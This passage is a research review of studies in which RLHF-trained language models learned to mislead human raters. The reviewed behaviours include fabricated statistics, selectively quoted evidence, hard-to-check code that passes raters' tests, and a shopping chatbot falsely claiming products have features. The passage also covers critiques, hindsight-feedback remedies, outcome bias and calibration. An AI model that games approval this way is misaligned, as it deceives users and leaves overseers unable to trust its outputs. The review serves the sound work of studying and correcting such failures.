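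In programming, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount (14.3 and 14.4 points), so if correctness stayed level, nearly all the new errors were false approvals. With the task-specific reward model, if correctness also stayed level, raters wrongly approved 10.8 more answers in every 100 and wrongly rejected 4.8 more. If RLHF had simply made every answer more convincing, we would not expect the extra rejections. They also offset some of the wrong approvals in the approval gap, which grew by only 6 points while the error rate grew by 15.6.

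Raters in that set-up ended with an error rate of 58.5%. About half of the model's answers in the reading task were correct, so a rater guessing at random would have been wrong about half the time. These raters did worse than that, even though they had the passage and were paid to be right.

Raters were also more confident in their mistakes after RLHF. In the reading task, they marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. In programming, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. They warn against treating these confidence levels as true probabilities, because they set the payments to discourage raters from choosing 50%.

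### Could the raters themselves explain it?

Most raters made more errors after RLHF. A paired t-test, which compares each rater's errors before and after RLHF, gave p-values of 0.003 for both reading set-ups and 0.049 for programming. The programming result is borderline and comes from ten people. These tests support generalizing to similar raters, but not to other training runs, which might have produced a more or less misleading model from the same starting point.

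The evidence on effort is good for programming and weak for reading. After RLHF, the programmers spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so the time they spent could not have shown a difference in effort.

Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' skill. Readers with an hour per question, or professional programmers, might have caught most of the errors, so the figures apply to competent people working quickly. Many paid annotators fit that description, but the anonymous visitors who vote on a public website are probably less competent.

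### How wrong outputs won approval

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its inventions became more convincing. Before RLHF, they were often irrelevant or nonsensical, and raters noticed. After RLHF, the model chose the wrong answer to a question about open access (making academic papers free to read) and supported it with made-up estimates of the billions that open access would add to national economies. The rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

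The trained model also argued more consistently. In one case, the earlier model defended answer A and then answer B, which revealed its error, whereas the trained model defended the same wrong answer throughout. The trained model could also mislead with genuine quotations. When a question asked whether the Belphins in a story were robots or aliens, both models wrongly answered aliens and quoted the story in support. A rater rejected the earlier model's quotations as irrelevant but accepted the trained model's as the evidence needed.

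Wrong programs written after RLHF tended to pass the raters' tests. In one comparison, the program from the model before RLHF passed 58.1% of the official tests, while the one from the model after RLHF passed only 32.6%. The first program was clearly laid out, and the rater could see that it had missed a condition. The second had so many tangled branches that the rater wrote three tests instead, and the program passed all of them. Across the sample, wrong programs after RLHF had fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and more possible paths through the code, which makes a program harder to follow.

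Raters also looked for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. In a problem about selling cinema tickets, the earlier model's program checked the two previous customers even when there weren't two, and the rater spotted the error at once. The trained model made fewer such mistakes, so its remaining errors were ones raters did not look for.

Not all of this is manipulation in the sense of exploiting a weakness in judgement. Avoiding a common bug is good programming, and a model rewarded for passing easy tests will naturally learn to pass them. The raters' estimates still became less accurate, so the programs misled them. The invented statistics are stronger evidence of manipulation, because they win approval by appearing authoritative and give the rater no true information.

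Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe on a model that they had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared. It separated flawed from sound programs almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. On the model trained with ordinary RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues had improved it. One possible reason is that the model with the trigger had learned when to write bad code, while a model that has only learned to write plausible programs may have no internal signal that marks the wrong ones.

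### Training on the answer key

To test whether the flawed scores caused the problem, Wen and colleagues trained further models that were rewarded only for choosing the correct answer or writing a program that passed every test. People then judged the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false approval rate increased much less than it had with the flawed scores. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and raters often ticked "not sure". In programming, raters became more confident and better calibrated.

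This control rules out the possibility that reinforcement learning makes outputs misleading whatever the reward. It also shows that the PPO code could raise correctness when the reward allowed it. It can't show that a normal reward model would have the same effect as the ones in the experiment. Most developers have a reward model with human weaknesses but enough information to do its job, which is a case between a perfect answer key and a reward model with faults of its own. Wen and colleagues did not test that case, and the critique of their paper is largely about it.

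### Passages that stopped too soon

Chandna and colleagues set out to extend the experiment with feedback from AI systems instead of people. They reran the reading task with the published code and the general reward model, and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting model they released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

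The cause seemed to be the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens. Llama-2 can take in up to 4,096, though the longest stories would not have fitted within that limit either. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare each shortened story with the original and judge whether it still settled the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions, which developers set aside to check progress. GPT-4o was a competent judge, choosing the right answer from the full story 95% and 92% of the time on the same two sets. However, its instructions required a shortened story to settle the answer unambiguously, so some that failed may still have allowed a better guess than chance.

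These figures put a rough ceiling on the accuracy the model could learn. If it answered all of the remaining 11.4% of training questions correctly and guessed on the other 88.6%, it would be right 11.4 + 44.3 = 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% if it guessed on every question. Its accuracy was about 52% before RLHF and about 50% after. Correctness did not improve, but the model was close to guessing from the start and had little room to improve.

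The reward models had even less information. They saw the question, the two options, and the model's choice and argument, but not the story, so they could not tell an invented quotation from a real one. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without any stories. The general reward model had been trained on ordinary chat, where it could presumably often see what it needed to judge a response, but here it had to judge arguments about a text it could not see.

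Chandna and colleagues argue that any developer who noticed these faults would treat them as bugs and fix them. If they are right, the experiment belongs with the earlier ones in which researchers built the incentive to mislead into the training.

The programming task has a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues estimate affected roughly 30 to 35% of them. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense code and so caused part of the drop in readability. But most problems fitted within the limit, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in programming. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore the most reliable of the three results.

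### A corrected rerun without raters

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading task with the general reward model and corrected the faults. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, which required replacing Llama-2 with Llama-3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that can read up to 128,000 tokens. They also had the model write out its reasoning before choosing an answer, and gave the reward model new instructions similar to those in the earlier debate experiment.

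In this run, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. In the original run, accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%. The difference is strong evidence that the original training had stopped the model from learning the task, and that a model with the full story can earn a high reward by answering correctly.

Besides restoring the missing story text, the rerun told the reward model to judge whether the chosen answer was correct and to distrust any quotation that a checker had not matched to the story. Both instructions reduce the reward for invented evidence, and a reward model built from general chat preferences would not normally be given them. The corrected experiment therefore favours honesty more than the original set-up would have with only the missing text restored.

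To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the new instructions but restored the old faults, shortening the stories again and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story was essential for learning the task. But the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. Either the new model or the new instructions had removed it, and the researchers did not test the two separately. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

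This result fits poorly with their summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing stories, because their own test removed the pattern without restoring the stories. They reply in effect that the original finding is fragile whichever change was responsible, since it depends either on one older model or on one way of writing the instructions. That criticism is reasonable, but it differs from the one in their summary.

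A larger limitation of the rerun is that it had no human raters. Wen and colleagues used the raters' errors to measure how much the model misled them, but the rerun measured only the model's accuracy and reward. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. For example, accuracy could rise from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, while the share of wrong answers that raters approve rises from an invented 45% to an invented 70%.

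| Invented approval figures, per 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 51 | 28 |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 45% | 70% |
| Wrong answers approved | 23 | 20 |

The raters would approve fewer wrong answers in total, and most users would be better off, but each wrong answer would be much harder to catch. For the same reason, accuracy that stays near chance in the partial rerun does not show that the model's wrong answers had stopped becoming more persuasive. Like Wen and colleagues, Chandna and colleagues argue that a model probably has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. This makes it less likely that their corrected model misleads people, but only human ratings could settle whether it does.

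They also reran only one of the three set-ups. They see no reason why the task-specific reward model would be unaffected, since it too had learned without the stories, which seems right. They left the programming result largely untested, apart from counting how many problems and solutions exceeded the limits and checking the starting model's accuracy, which was 35%.

### The reply

Chandna and colleagues also posted their critique on the online forum LessWrong in December 2025. The post included a reply from the original paper's team, after the two sides had failed to agree in private.

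The reply defends the faults in the reward models as part of the design. It describes the experiment as a model organism, a term from biology that AI researchers use for a model they create with a known fault to study that fault. In this view, the misleading was unintended because nobody instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. The researchers gave it a reward that could be exploited, as many real rewards can, and the model turned out to fool people who were different from the reward model and better informed.

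The reply defends the experiment's realism by arguing that common training software also shortens texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones even if the largest laboratories can. The researchers withheld the stories from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, as earlier research on debate had done. The reply accepts that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line in different places.

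Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper mentions none of this. They add that the judges in the earlier debate research had other help, such as an opponent who argued the other side or a tool that verified quotations. The paper presented its method as standard and innocuous, and a reader would not have guessed that the model had usually seen too little of the story to answer.

The reply defends shortening the story for the reward model more convincingly than shortening it for the model being trained. A reward model without the story does resemble a hurried annotator in some ways, although Wen and colleagues' own raters had the story in front of them. Shortening the story for the model being trained only takes away its honest way of earning a reward, and doesn't imitate any weakness of human raters. Still, the critique doesn't refute one finding of the original experiment. Arguments that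 a small model had learned to write for a judge without the story also misled people who had the story and three minutes to judge. This misleading carried over from a reward model to human raters, and a company that trained on shortened documents by accident could reproduce it.

### Controls for the next experiment

To show that ordinary RLHF caused a rise in raters' errors, a study needs several controls besides comparing ratings with an answer key before and after training. Wen and colleagues had some of these controls.

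| Control | Explanation it tests | In Wen and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The same raters judge both models, without knowing which is which | Different or biased groups of raters | Yes |
| Raters pass a screening before the main experiment | Careless or dishonest raters | Yes, though it also removed the most persuadable |
| Effort is free to vary, and someone measures it | Raters giving up | Programming only |
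| A comparison run trains on true correctness | Reinforcement learning itself | Yes, on 160 questions |
| The model sees everything it needs for a correct answer | Persuasion as the only thing left to learn | No for reading, partly for programming |
| The reward model sees the evidence that raters see | Invented evidence that goes unpunished | No for reading |
| The starting model does better than chance | A model that was guessing all along | No for reading |

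The missing-information controls work best if researchers vary them separately. This would take four training runs, in which the model has either the full text or a shortened one, and the reward model either has the text or does not. Every run should use the same starting model and instructions, which the rerun by Chandna and colleagues did not do, and raters should judge the outputs of all four. If the false approval rate rose only when both models lacked the full text, faulty training would be the cause. If it also rose when both had the full text, ordinary RLHF would be responsible. Repeating each run a few times would show how much the result varies by chance.

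As a first step on the programming task, researchers could, without new training, compare the false approval rate on problems that fit within 384 tokens with the rate on longer ones. A similar rise in both rates would suggest that the missing text was not the main cause. This would not be conclusive, because the model could have applied habits it learned on shortened problems to complete ones.

Studies that screen raters should report the screening. If they also published the verdicts of the raters they dropped, readers could see how much the false approval rate depends on who is judging. For reading tasks, studies need either a time limit that some raters don't reach or another measure of effort, such as how much of the passage raters open or scroll through.

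Since the critique, nobody appears to have published a rerun with human raters or a version with a larger or more recent model. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses the original result as an example of a sudden jump in a model's behaviour and attributes the jump to reward models that inherit human biases, but the missing stories now put that explanation in doubt. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF on several sets of prompts. After training, more than 80% of the responses received the top rating of 5, and in a simulated marketplace the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading with true statements. Those counts describe the responses, so they don't show whether raters were fooled or noticed the vague language and didn't mind it. Telling these apart requires counting the raters' own errors, as Wen and colleagues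 did.

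## Ratings before and after the outcome is known

Advice often can't be checked against a known correct answer. Someone who buys a television on a chatbot's recommendation may not find out whether it does what she needs until she gets it home. Researchers can still check her rating of the advice by asking for it both before and after she learns how the purchase turned out. They call the second rating a hindsight rating. If people rate advice highly at first and much lower once they know the outcome, the advice may have misled them. But they may also be blaming the adviser for bad luck, so these experiments are harder to interpret than those with known correct answers.

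### One rater twice, or two groups once

In the simplest design, the same person rates the advice, learns the outcome and rates again. The person, the conversation and the decision stay the same, so a strict rater is strict both times and her strictness cancels out when the two ratings are compared. But she remembers her first rating and may stick to it to seem consistent. She may also guess from the repeated question that the researchers expect her to change her mind.

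Researchers can instead assign people at random to two groups and tell only one group the outcome, so that nobody has an earlier rating to defend. But both groups must judge the same advice, which is difficult if each person has their own conversation with the AI system, so researchers may have to show them recorded conversations.

Separate groups also require more people. Suppose ratings have standard deviation σ, and each person's two ratings have correlation ρ. If n people each rate twice, the average change has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. If N people split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups has variance 4σ²/N. The designs are equally precise when N = 2n/(1 − ρ), so with a correlation of 0.5, separate groups need four times as many people.

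In both designs, the hindsight rating is still an opinion, so a study should also record the outcome itself.

### A rating as a forecast

The value of much advice depends on what happens after someone acts on it, so a person who rates such advice immediately has to predict the result. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues call this prediction the foresight value, defined as the average utility she expects given her beliefs after the conversation. An AI system can raise this value by helping her make a better choice or by making her more optimistic about a bad one, and training on immediate ratings rewards both.

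They propose replacing her prediction with an outcome that the system's words can influence only by changing what she does. The outcome may be real, or it may come from a world model, a program that predicts what will happen next. If the chatbot talks her into buying a television, the world model predicts whether that television will meet her needs, without using the sales talk as input.

Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far into the future the rater has to see. If she sees N further steps, the error in comparing two courses of action is at most

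γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step, and γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for N = 0, which corresponds to ordinary RLHF. It falls to about 1.1 for N = 20 and 0.05 for N = 50. This is a worst case, and it assumes that the rater judges the outcomes she sees without bias.

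### The shopping task

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues built a simulated online shop. Each scenario has three products of one kind, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot can see the table of features, so the customer has to ask about them. Some entries are "not specified", so the chatbot doesn't have that information either. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution.

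Because the researchers wrote the table, they can calculate how good a purchase is without asking anyone. They define true utility as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if she buys a product that fails her requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest product that meets the requirement, divided by the price she paid

If two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one has a utility of 1 and the more expensive one has a utility of 0.77.

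Liang and colleagues trained an immediate and a hindsight version of a chatbot. For the immediate version, a judge compared conversations from two shops and chose the more satisfying one. For the hindsight version, the judge was told before choosing whether the product it had bought met the requirement. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both customer and judge for both versions, so neither chatbot learned from human ratings. The researchers compared this model with 30 people on each of 10 scenarios. It chose the same shop as the majority in all 10, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but a judge that disagreed with the majority in a fifth of all scenarios could still plausibly match it in all 10.

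The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on feedback from simulated customers. With immediate ratings, the chatbot's satisfaction score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, was 0.97, but its customers' true utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18.

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same research group later examined what a chatbot trained on immediate feedback tells customers. They took the cheapest product in each scenario, varied what the chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted, and used a language model to record whether the chatbot claimed the product had it.

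| What the chatbot knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the chatbot recommended the cheapest product in similar terms regardless of what was in the table. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the facts, but mostly had not become confused about them.

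They also estimated the loss in customers' true utility associated with each kind of misleading language. For paltering, the loss was 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards, with the other kinds held constant. For unverified claims, it was about the same before and after (0.58 and 0.53). These are associations, and the loss for paltering may be partly due to the scenarios in which it occurs. The incentive to palter is strongest when the cheap product lacks the feature, and customers in those scenarios may have had worse choices to begin with.

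### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. They drew 10 scenarios at random from a test set of 1,200 and assigned 20 people to each, 10 per chatbot. Each person saw only one scenario and one chatbot. The study ran as follows:

1. Participants saw the products, with their features hidden, and read their requirement.
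2. They asked the chatbot about the feature or the price, or said they were ready to decide. The researchers had generated the chatbot's answers in advance.
3. In a second round, they could ask for whatever they had skipped.
4. They bought a product or left without one, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.
5. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. People who had bought nothing learned nothing new.
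6. Everyone rated the chatbot again.
7. Buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first and third rows alone show that the immediate ratings failed. People rated the two chatbots almost identically, with a difference of 0.05 and a standard error of about 0.14, although one led to much worse purchases. Hindsight cannot have distorted the ratings, because people gave them before knowing the outcome, or true utility, because it comes from the product table.

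Liang and colleagues don't report how many purchases failed, but the averages and standard deviations of utility allow an estimate, because only a failed purchase has negative utility. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, an average of −0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.87 imply that between 47% and 52% of participants bought something that failed their requirement. For the other chatbot, the range is 6% to 15%. In both groups, failed purchases would be less common than reported regret, even as a share of buyers, so some people seem to have returned products that did what they needed, which makes regret a rougher measure than utility.

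The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings also serves as a control. If people lowered their ratings just because they were asked twice, both chatbots' ratings should have fallen. The hindsight-trained chatbot's ratings rose by 0.02 points while the other's fell by 1.09, which rules out repeated rating as the cause. The comparison doesn't rule out an overreaction to bad news, because most buyers who used the hindsight-trained chatbot received good news.

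The human study did not include the original chatbot from before either kind of training, so it can't show how much of the gap in utility arose because immediate feedback made one chatbot worse and how much because hindsight feedback made the other better. The claims counted in the later study suggest that much of the gap came from immediate feedback, since false claims about the cheapest product were far rarer before that training.

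The study also tested only ten sets of replies per chatbot, because the answers were generated in advance and people with the same scenario and chatbot would have read largely the same ones. The significance tests compare individual participants, which makes the results look more certain than ten scenarios justify. The researchers report that the hindsight chatbot did better consistently across scenarios, which makes a fluke less likely. A stronger concern is that participants received $1.10 for about five minutes and spent no money of their own, so they might have asked fewer questions than someone choosing a real television.

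### Bad luck and bad advice

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result was a matter of chance. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) established this tendency, called outcome bias, in a series of experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a 55-year-old man could have a heart operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but that kills 8% of patients. His physician decided to go ahead. Students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died, although the odds were the same. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average difference was 0.70 points. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

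A student might suspect that the physician knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with bets on a fair roulette wheel and told participants that the person choosing knew nothing more than they did. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants gave a man's choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

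Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of the story. Ratings after success and after failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The measures differ slightly, but a larger effect makes sense, because many of Baron and Hershey's students said they remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them. Even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations. Lewis and Simmons (2019) call the effect pervasive and note that it also appears in judgments about ethics.

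Memory may also have affected the shopping study, since participants rated the chatbot twice within a few minutes. Some may have kept their second rating close to the first, so the fall of 1.09 points could be smaller than it would have been with separate groups.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence, though. Baron and Hershey point out that if the decision maker knew things the judge doesn't, a bad result is a reason to suspect that the decision maker knew the risk and ignored it. They add that judging by results is most useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive the people who evaluate them. A chatbot that can see the product table and has learned to win approval fits this description.

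Most of the fall in ratings in the shopping study is therefore probably not outcome bias. The table fixed each product's features before the conversation began, so luck played almost no part. If a chatbot says that a television has 8K resolution and the buyer learns that it doesn't, it is reasonable for her to lower her rating because the chatbot told her something false. Luck could matter only for unspecified features, where an honest chatbot would admit that it didn't know and a customer might buy the product anyway and be disappointed.

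Outcome bias is a bigger problem for advice about investments, medical treatment or lawsuits, where good decisions often end badly. It could also distort training. Suppose a safe option is worth 5 points, and a risky one has a 70% chance of being worth 8 points and is otherwise worth nothing. The risky option is the better recommendation because it is worth 5.6 points on average. But if disappointed raters who got nothing rate it more than 2 points below its actual value of 0, its average rating drops below 5, and training on hindsight ratings teaches the system to recommend the safe option.

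### Honest advice with a bad outcome

To measure outcome bias separately, a study needs people who received honest advice and then had bad luck. A small change to the shopping task could produce such cases. Each television could have a 20% chance of arriving with a fault. One chatbot would tell customers about this risk, while another would assure them that the television is reliable. A random draw would then decide whether the television works.

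| Invented change in rating after the draw | Television works | Television is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest chatbot | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Misleading chatbot | +0.1 | −1.4 |

In this example, bad luck alone lowers the honest chatbot's ratings by 0.6 points, from +0.1 to −0.5. The misleading chatbot loses a further 0.9 points, which people deduct for having been misled. The researchers would also have to convince customers that the honest chatbot had given the right odds. Otherwise, a customer with a faulty television could reasonably suspect the chatbot of hiding something.

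Hindsight ratings detect misleading advice only when the advice fails, and no correction for outcome bias would fix this. In the left-hand column, customers who were misled but got a working television never find out, so their ratings stay high. Telling some customers what the chatbot knew, instead of how the television turned out, would deal with both this problem and outcome bias, since luck couldn't affect their second rating.

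Liang and colleagues did not include a group that received honest advice and a bad outcome. Some people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot ended up with a product that failed their requirement, so the researchers could check how those people's ratings changed. But by the estimate above there were only 6 to 15 of them, and the chatbot may have given some of them false information.

### Late, costly and simulated outcomes

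Outside an experiment, the result of advice may not be known for months. By then the person may have forgotten what the chatbot said, and other events will have affected the result. Hindsight bias is another problem. Baron and Hershey cite 1975 work by Fischhoff in which people who knew an outcome overestimated how predictable it had been. A rater who learns in December that an investment has failed may think that any competent adviser would have predicted it in January.

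Some outcomes are also too expensive or harmful to produce for the sake of a rating, so Liang and colleagues used simulated outcomes in training. They argue that the predictions don't have to be very accurate, because the errors don't depend on what the chatbot says and the chatbot has no incentive to distort the predictions. They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the much smaller Llama-2-7B. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

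However, a chatbot can benefit from the world model's errors without causing them. If the world model consistently overrates one brand, a chatbot that steers customers to that brand will get good hindsight ratings. In the shopping task, the world model only had to determine whether a product had a certain feature. For advice about health or money, it would have to predict far more, and a chatbot would have more errors to exploit.

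Even accurate information about an outcome may be incomplete. In one example, a simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told the customer that only the $950 machine did, and the customer bought it. The outcome showed that the racks were adjustable but not that the customer had overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. They also tested oracle hindsight, in which the judge sees everything, and it brought ratings closer to true utility. But outside a simulation, people rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

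The same applies to customers who bought nothing. They learned nothing new before their second rating, so it could not show that the chatbot had talked them out of a good product. Hindsight feedback is therefore much better for detecting wrongly recommended products than wrongly rejected ones.

### Wrong estimates without training on approval

People can badly misjudge how much an AI system helps them, even when nobody has trained it on their ratings. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case from a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and predicted how long each would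 take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude models from early 2025. After the study, they estimated how much the tools had changed their working time.

| Source | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
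| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Recorded time | +19% |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they had needed about 80 minutes with it, but they had needed about 119. The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect on completion time runs from +2% to +39%, so their estimate was off by 22 percentage points even at the favourable end. They misjudged the effect of AI even though they could tell long tasks from short ones. The correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

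The developers logged their own hours, so the recorded times are not fully independent of them. But they logged each task separately, and Becker and colleagues had screen recordings to check the logs against. The researchers also found a similar slowdown with other measures of time and other statistical methods. The ground truth here is a sum of many small reports, and it contradicts an estimate based on one overall impression.

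The developers had already done the tasks when they gave their second estimate, but it hardly differed from their first. They did each task only once, either with AI or without, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way, and nobody had yet shown them the comparison. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, although the researchers found the evidence for this unclear. A hindsight rating is of little use if the rater has nothing to compare the outcome with.

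This overestimate is not evidence of manipulation. The companies behind these models use human feedback, but nobody had trained the models on these developers' estimates of time saved. The economists and machine learning experts, who did not work on the tasks, overestimated the benefit even more. Much of the optimism therefore seems to have come from general expectations about AI.

METR has since run a second trial to update the measurement. It began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, and METR (2026) reported the results in February. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval −38% to +9%), and 4% less for the 47 new developers (interval −15% to +9%). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and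 between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others.

A developer who says in 2026 that AI makes her faster may therefore be right. The new figures are for different tools, so the first trial still shows that developers misjudged the effect of early-2025 tools. The February update doesn't compare the new times with a new average of the developers' estimates, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the two has narrowed.

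A May survey by METR (2026) suggests that people's estimates have risen further. Among 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimated increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. Two had public work that it could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical.

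To METR's knowledge, the 2025 trial is still the only study that has both surveyed people about their productivity gains and measured those same people's gains. Another one will be difficult to run, because researchers need developers to work without AI to measure how much time it saves, and the developers who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

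## Changes in raters' confidence and leniency

The developers in METR's first trial were wrong about how much time AI saved them, and they had little reason to check. Confidence matters for raters in the same way, because a rater who wrongly approves an answer is more likely to check it or ask a colleague if they have doubts.

Suppose raters wrongly approve 20 answers, and a company rechecks every verdict given with less than full confidence. If the raters were unsure about 15 of the 20, only five bad answers get through. If an AI system's arguments make them certain about all 20, all 20 get through, although the raters' false approval rate is the same. There is some evidence that overconfident people skip such checks. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance on a task relied less on an AI system's advice and did worse than people who judged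 themselves accurately.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A rater is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. For example, when she gives answers an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them should be correct. She is overconfident if her confidence is higher than her accuracy.

A rater can be well calibrated without being useful. If half of all answers are correct, a rater who says "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A good measure should also reward her for giving correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, and the Brier score rewards both this and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the probability she gave that each answer was correct and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and saying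 "50%" every time gives 0.25.

To split the score into parts, group the answers by the confidence she stated:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- **Calibration error** is the squared difference between a group's stated confidence and the share of it that was correct.
- **Resolution** is the squared difference between a group's share correct and the share correct overall. It is high when her confidence separates good answers from bad ones.
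- **Uncertainty** is the overall share correct times the overall share wrong. It depends only on the answers.

Calibration error and resolution are averages over the groups, weighted by group size. In an invented example, a rater judges 20 answers before she starts working with a persuasive chatbot and 20 afterwards. Ten answers in each set are correct, and she always gives her confidence as either 90% or 30%.

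| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers she rated 90% | 10, of which 7 correct | 15, of which 8 correct |
| Answers she rated 30% | 10, of which 3 correct | 5, of which 2 correct |
| Calibration error | 0.020 | 0.103 |
| Resolution | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.35 |

In the first column, only the group she rated 90% is miscalibrated, because 70% of those answers were correct. That group holds half of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. The share of correct answers in each group is 20 points from the overall 50%, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Afterwards she does worse than she would have by saying "50%" to everything.

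About 0.08 of the increase in her score comes from calibration and about 0.04 from resolution. A company can correct poor calibration without her help. If the answers she rates "90%" are correct 53% of the time, it can treat "90%" as 53%. But no such adjustment can recover lost resolution, because her ratings are now almost useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

### Paying for honest confidence

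These calculations only work if raters report what they believe. A proper scoring rule is a rule for payment under which a rater expects to earn the most by reporting her true belief. The Brier score gives one. If she thinks an answer has probability p of being correct and reports f, her expected penalty is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change the last term, and the term before it is smallest when f equals p.

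Wen and colleagues used a different rule for the students who judged programs, basing their pay on how confident they were in their verdict and whether it was right.

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay if the verdict is right with probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | 1 + 8p |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | 2 + 2p |
| 50% | $2 | $2 | 2 |

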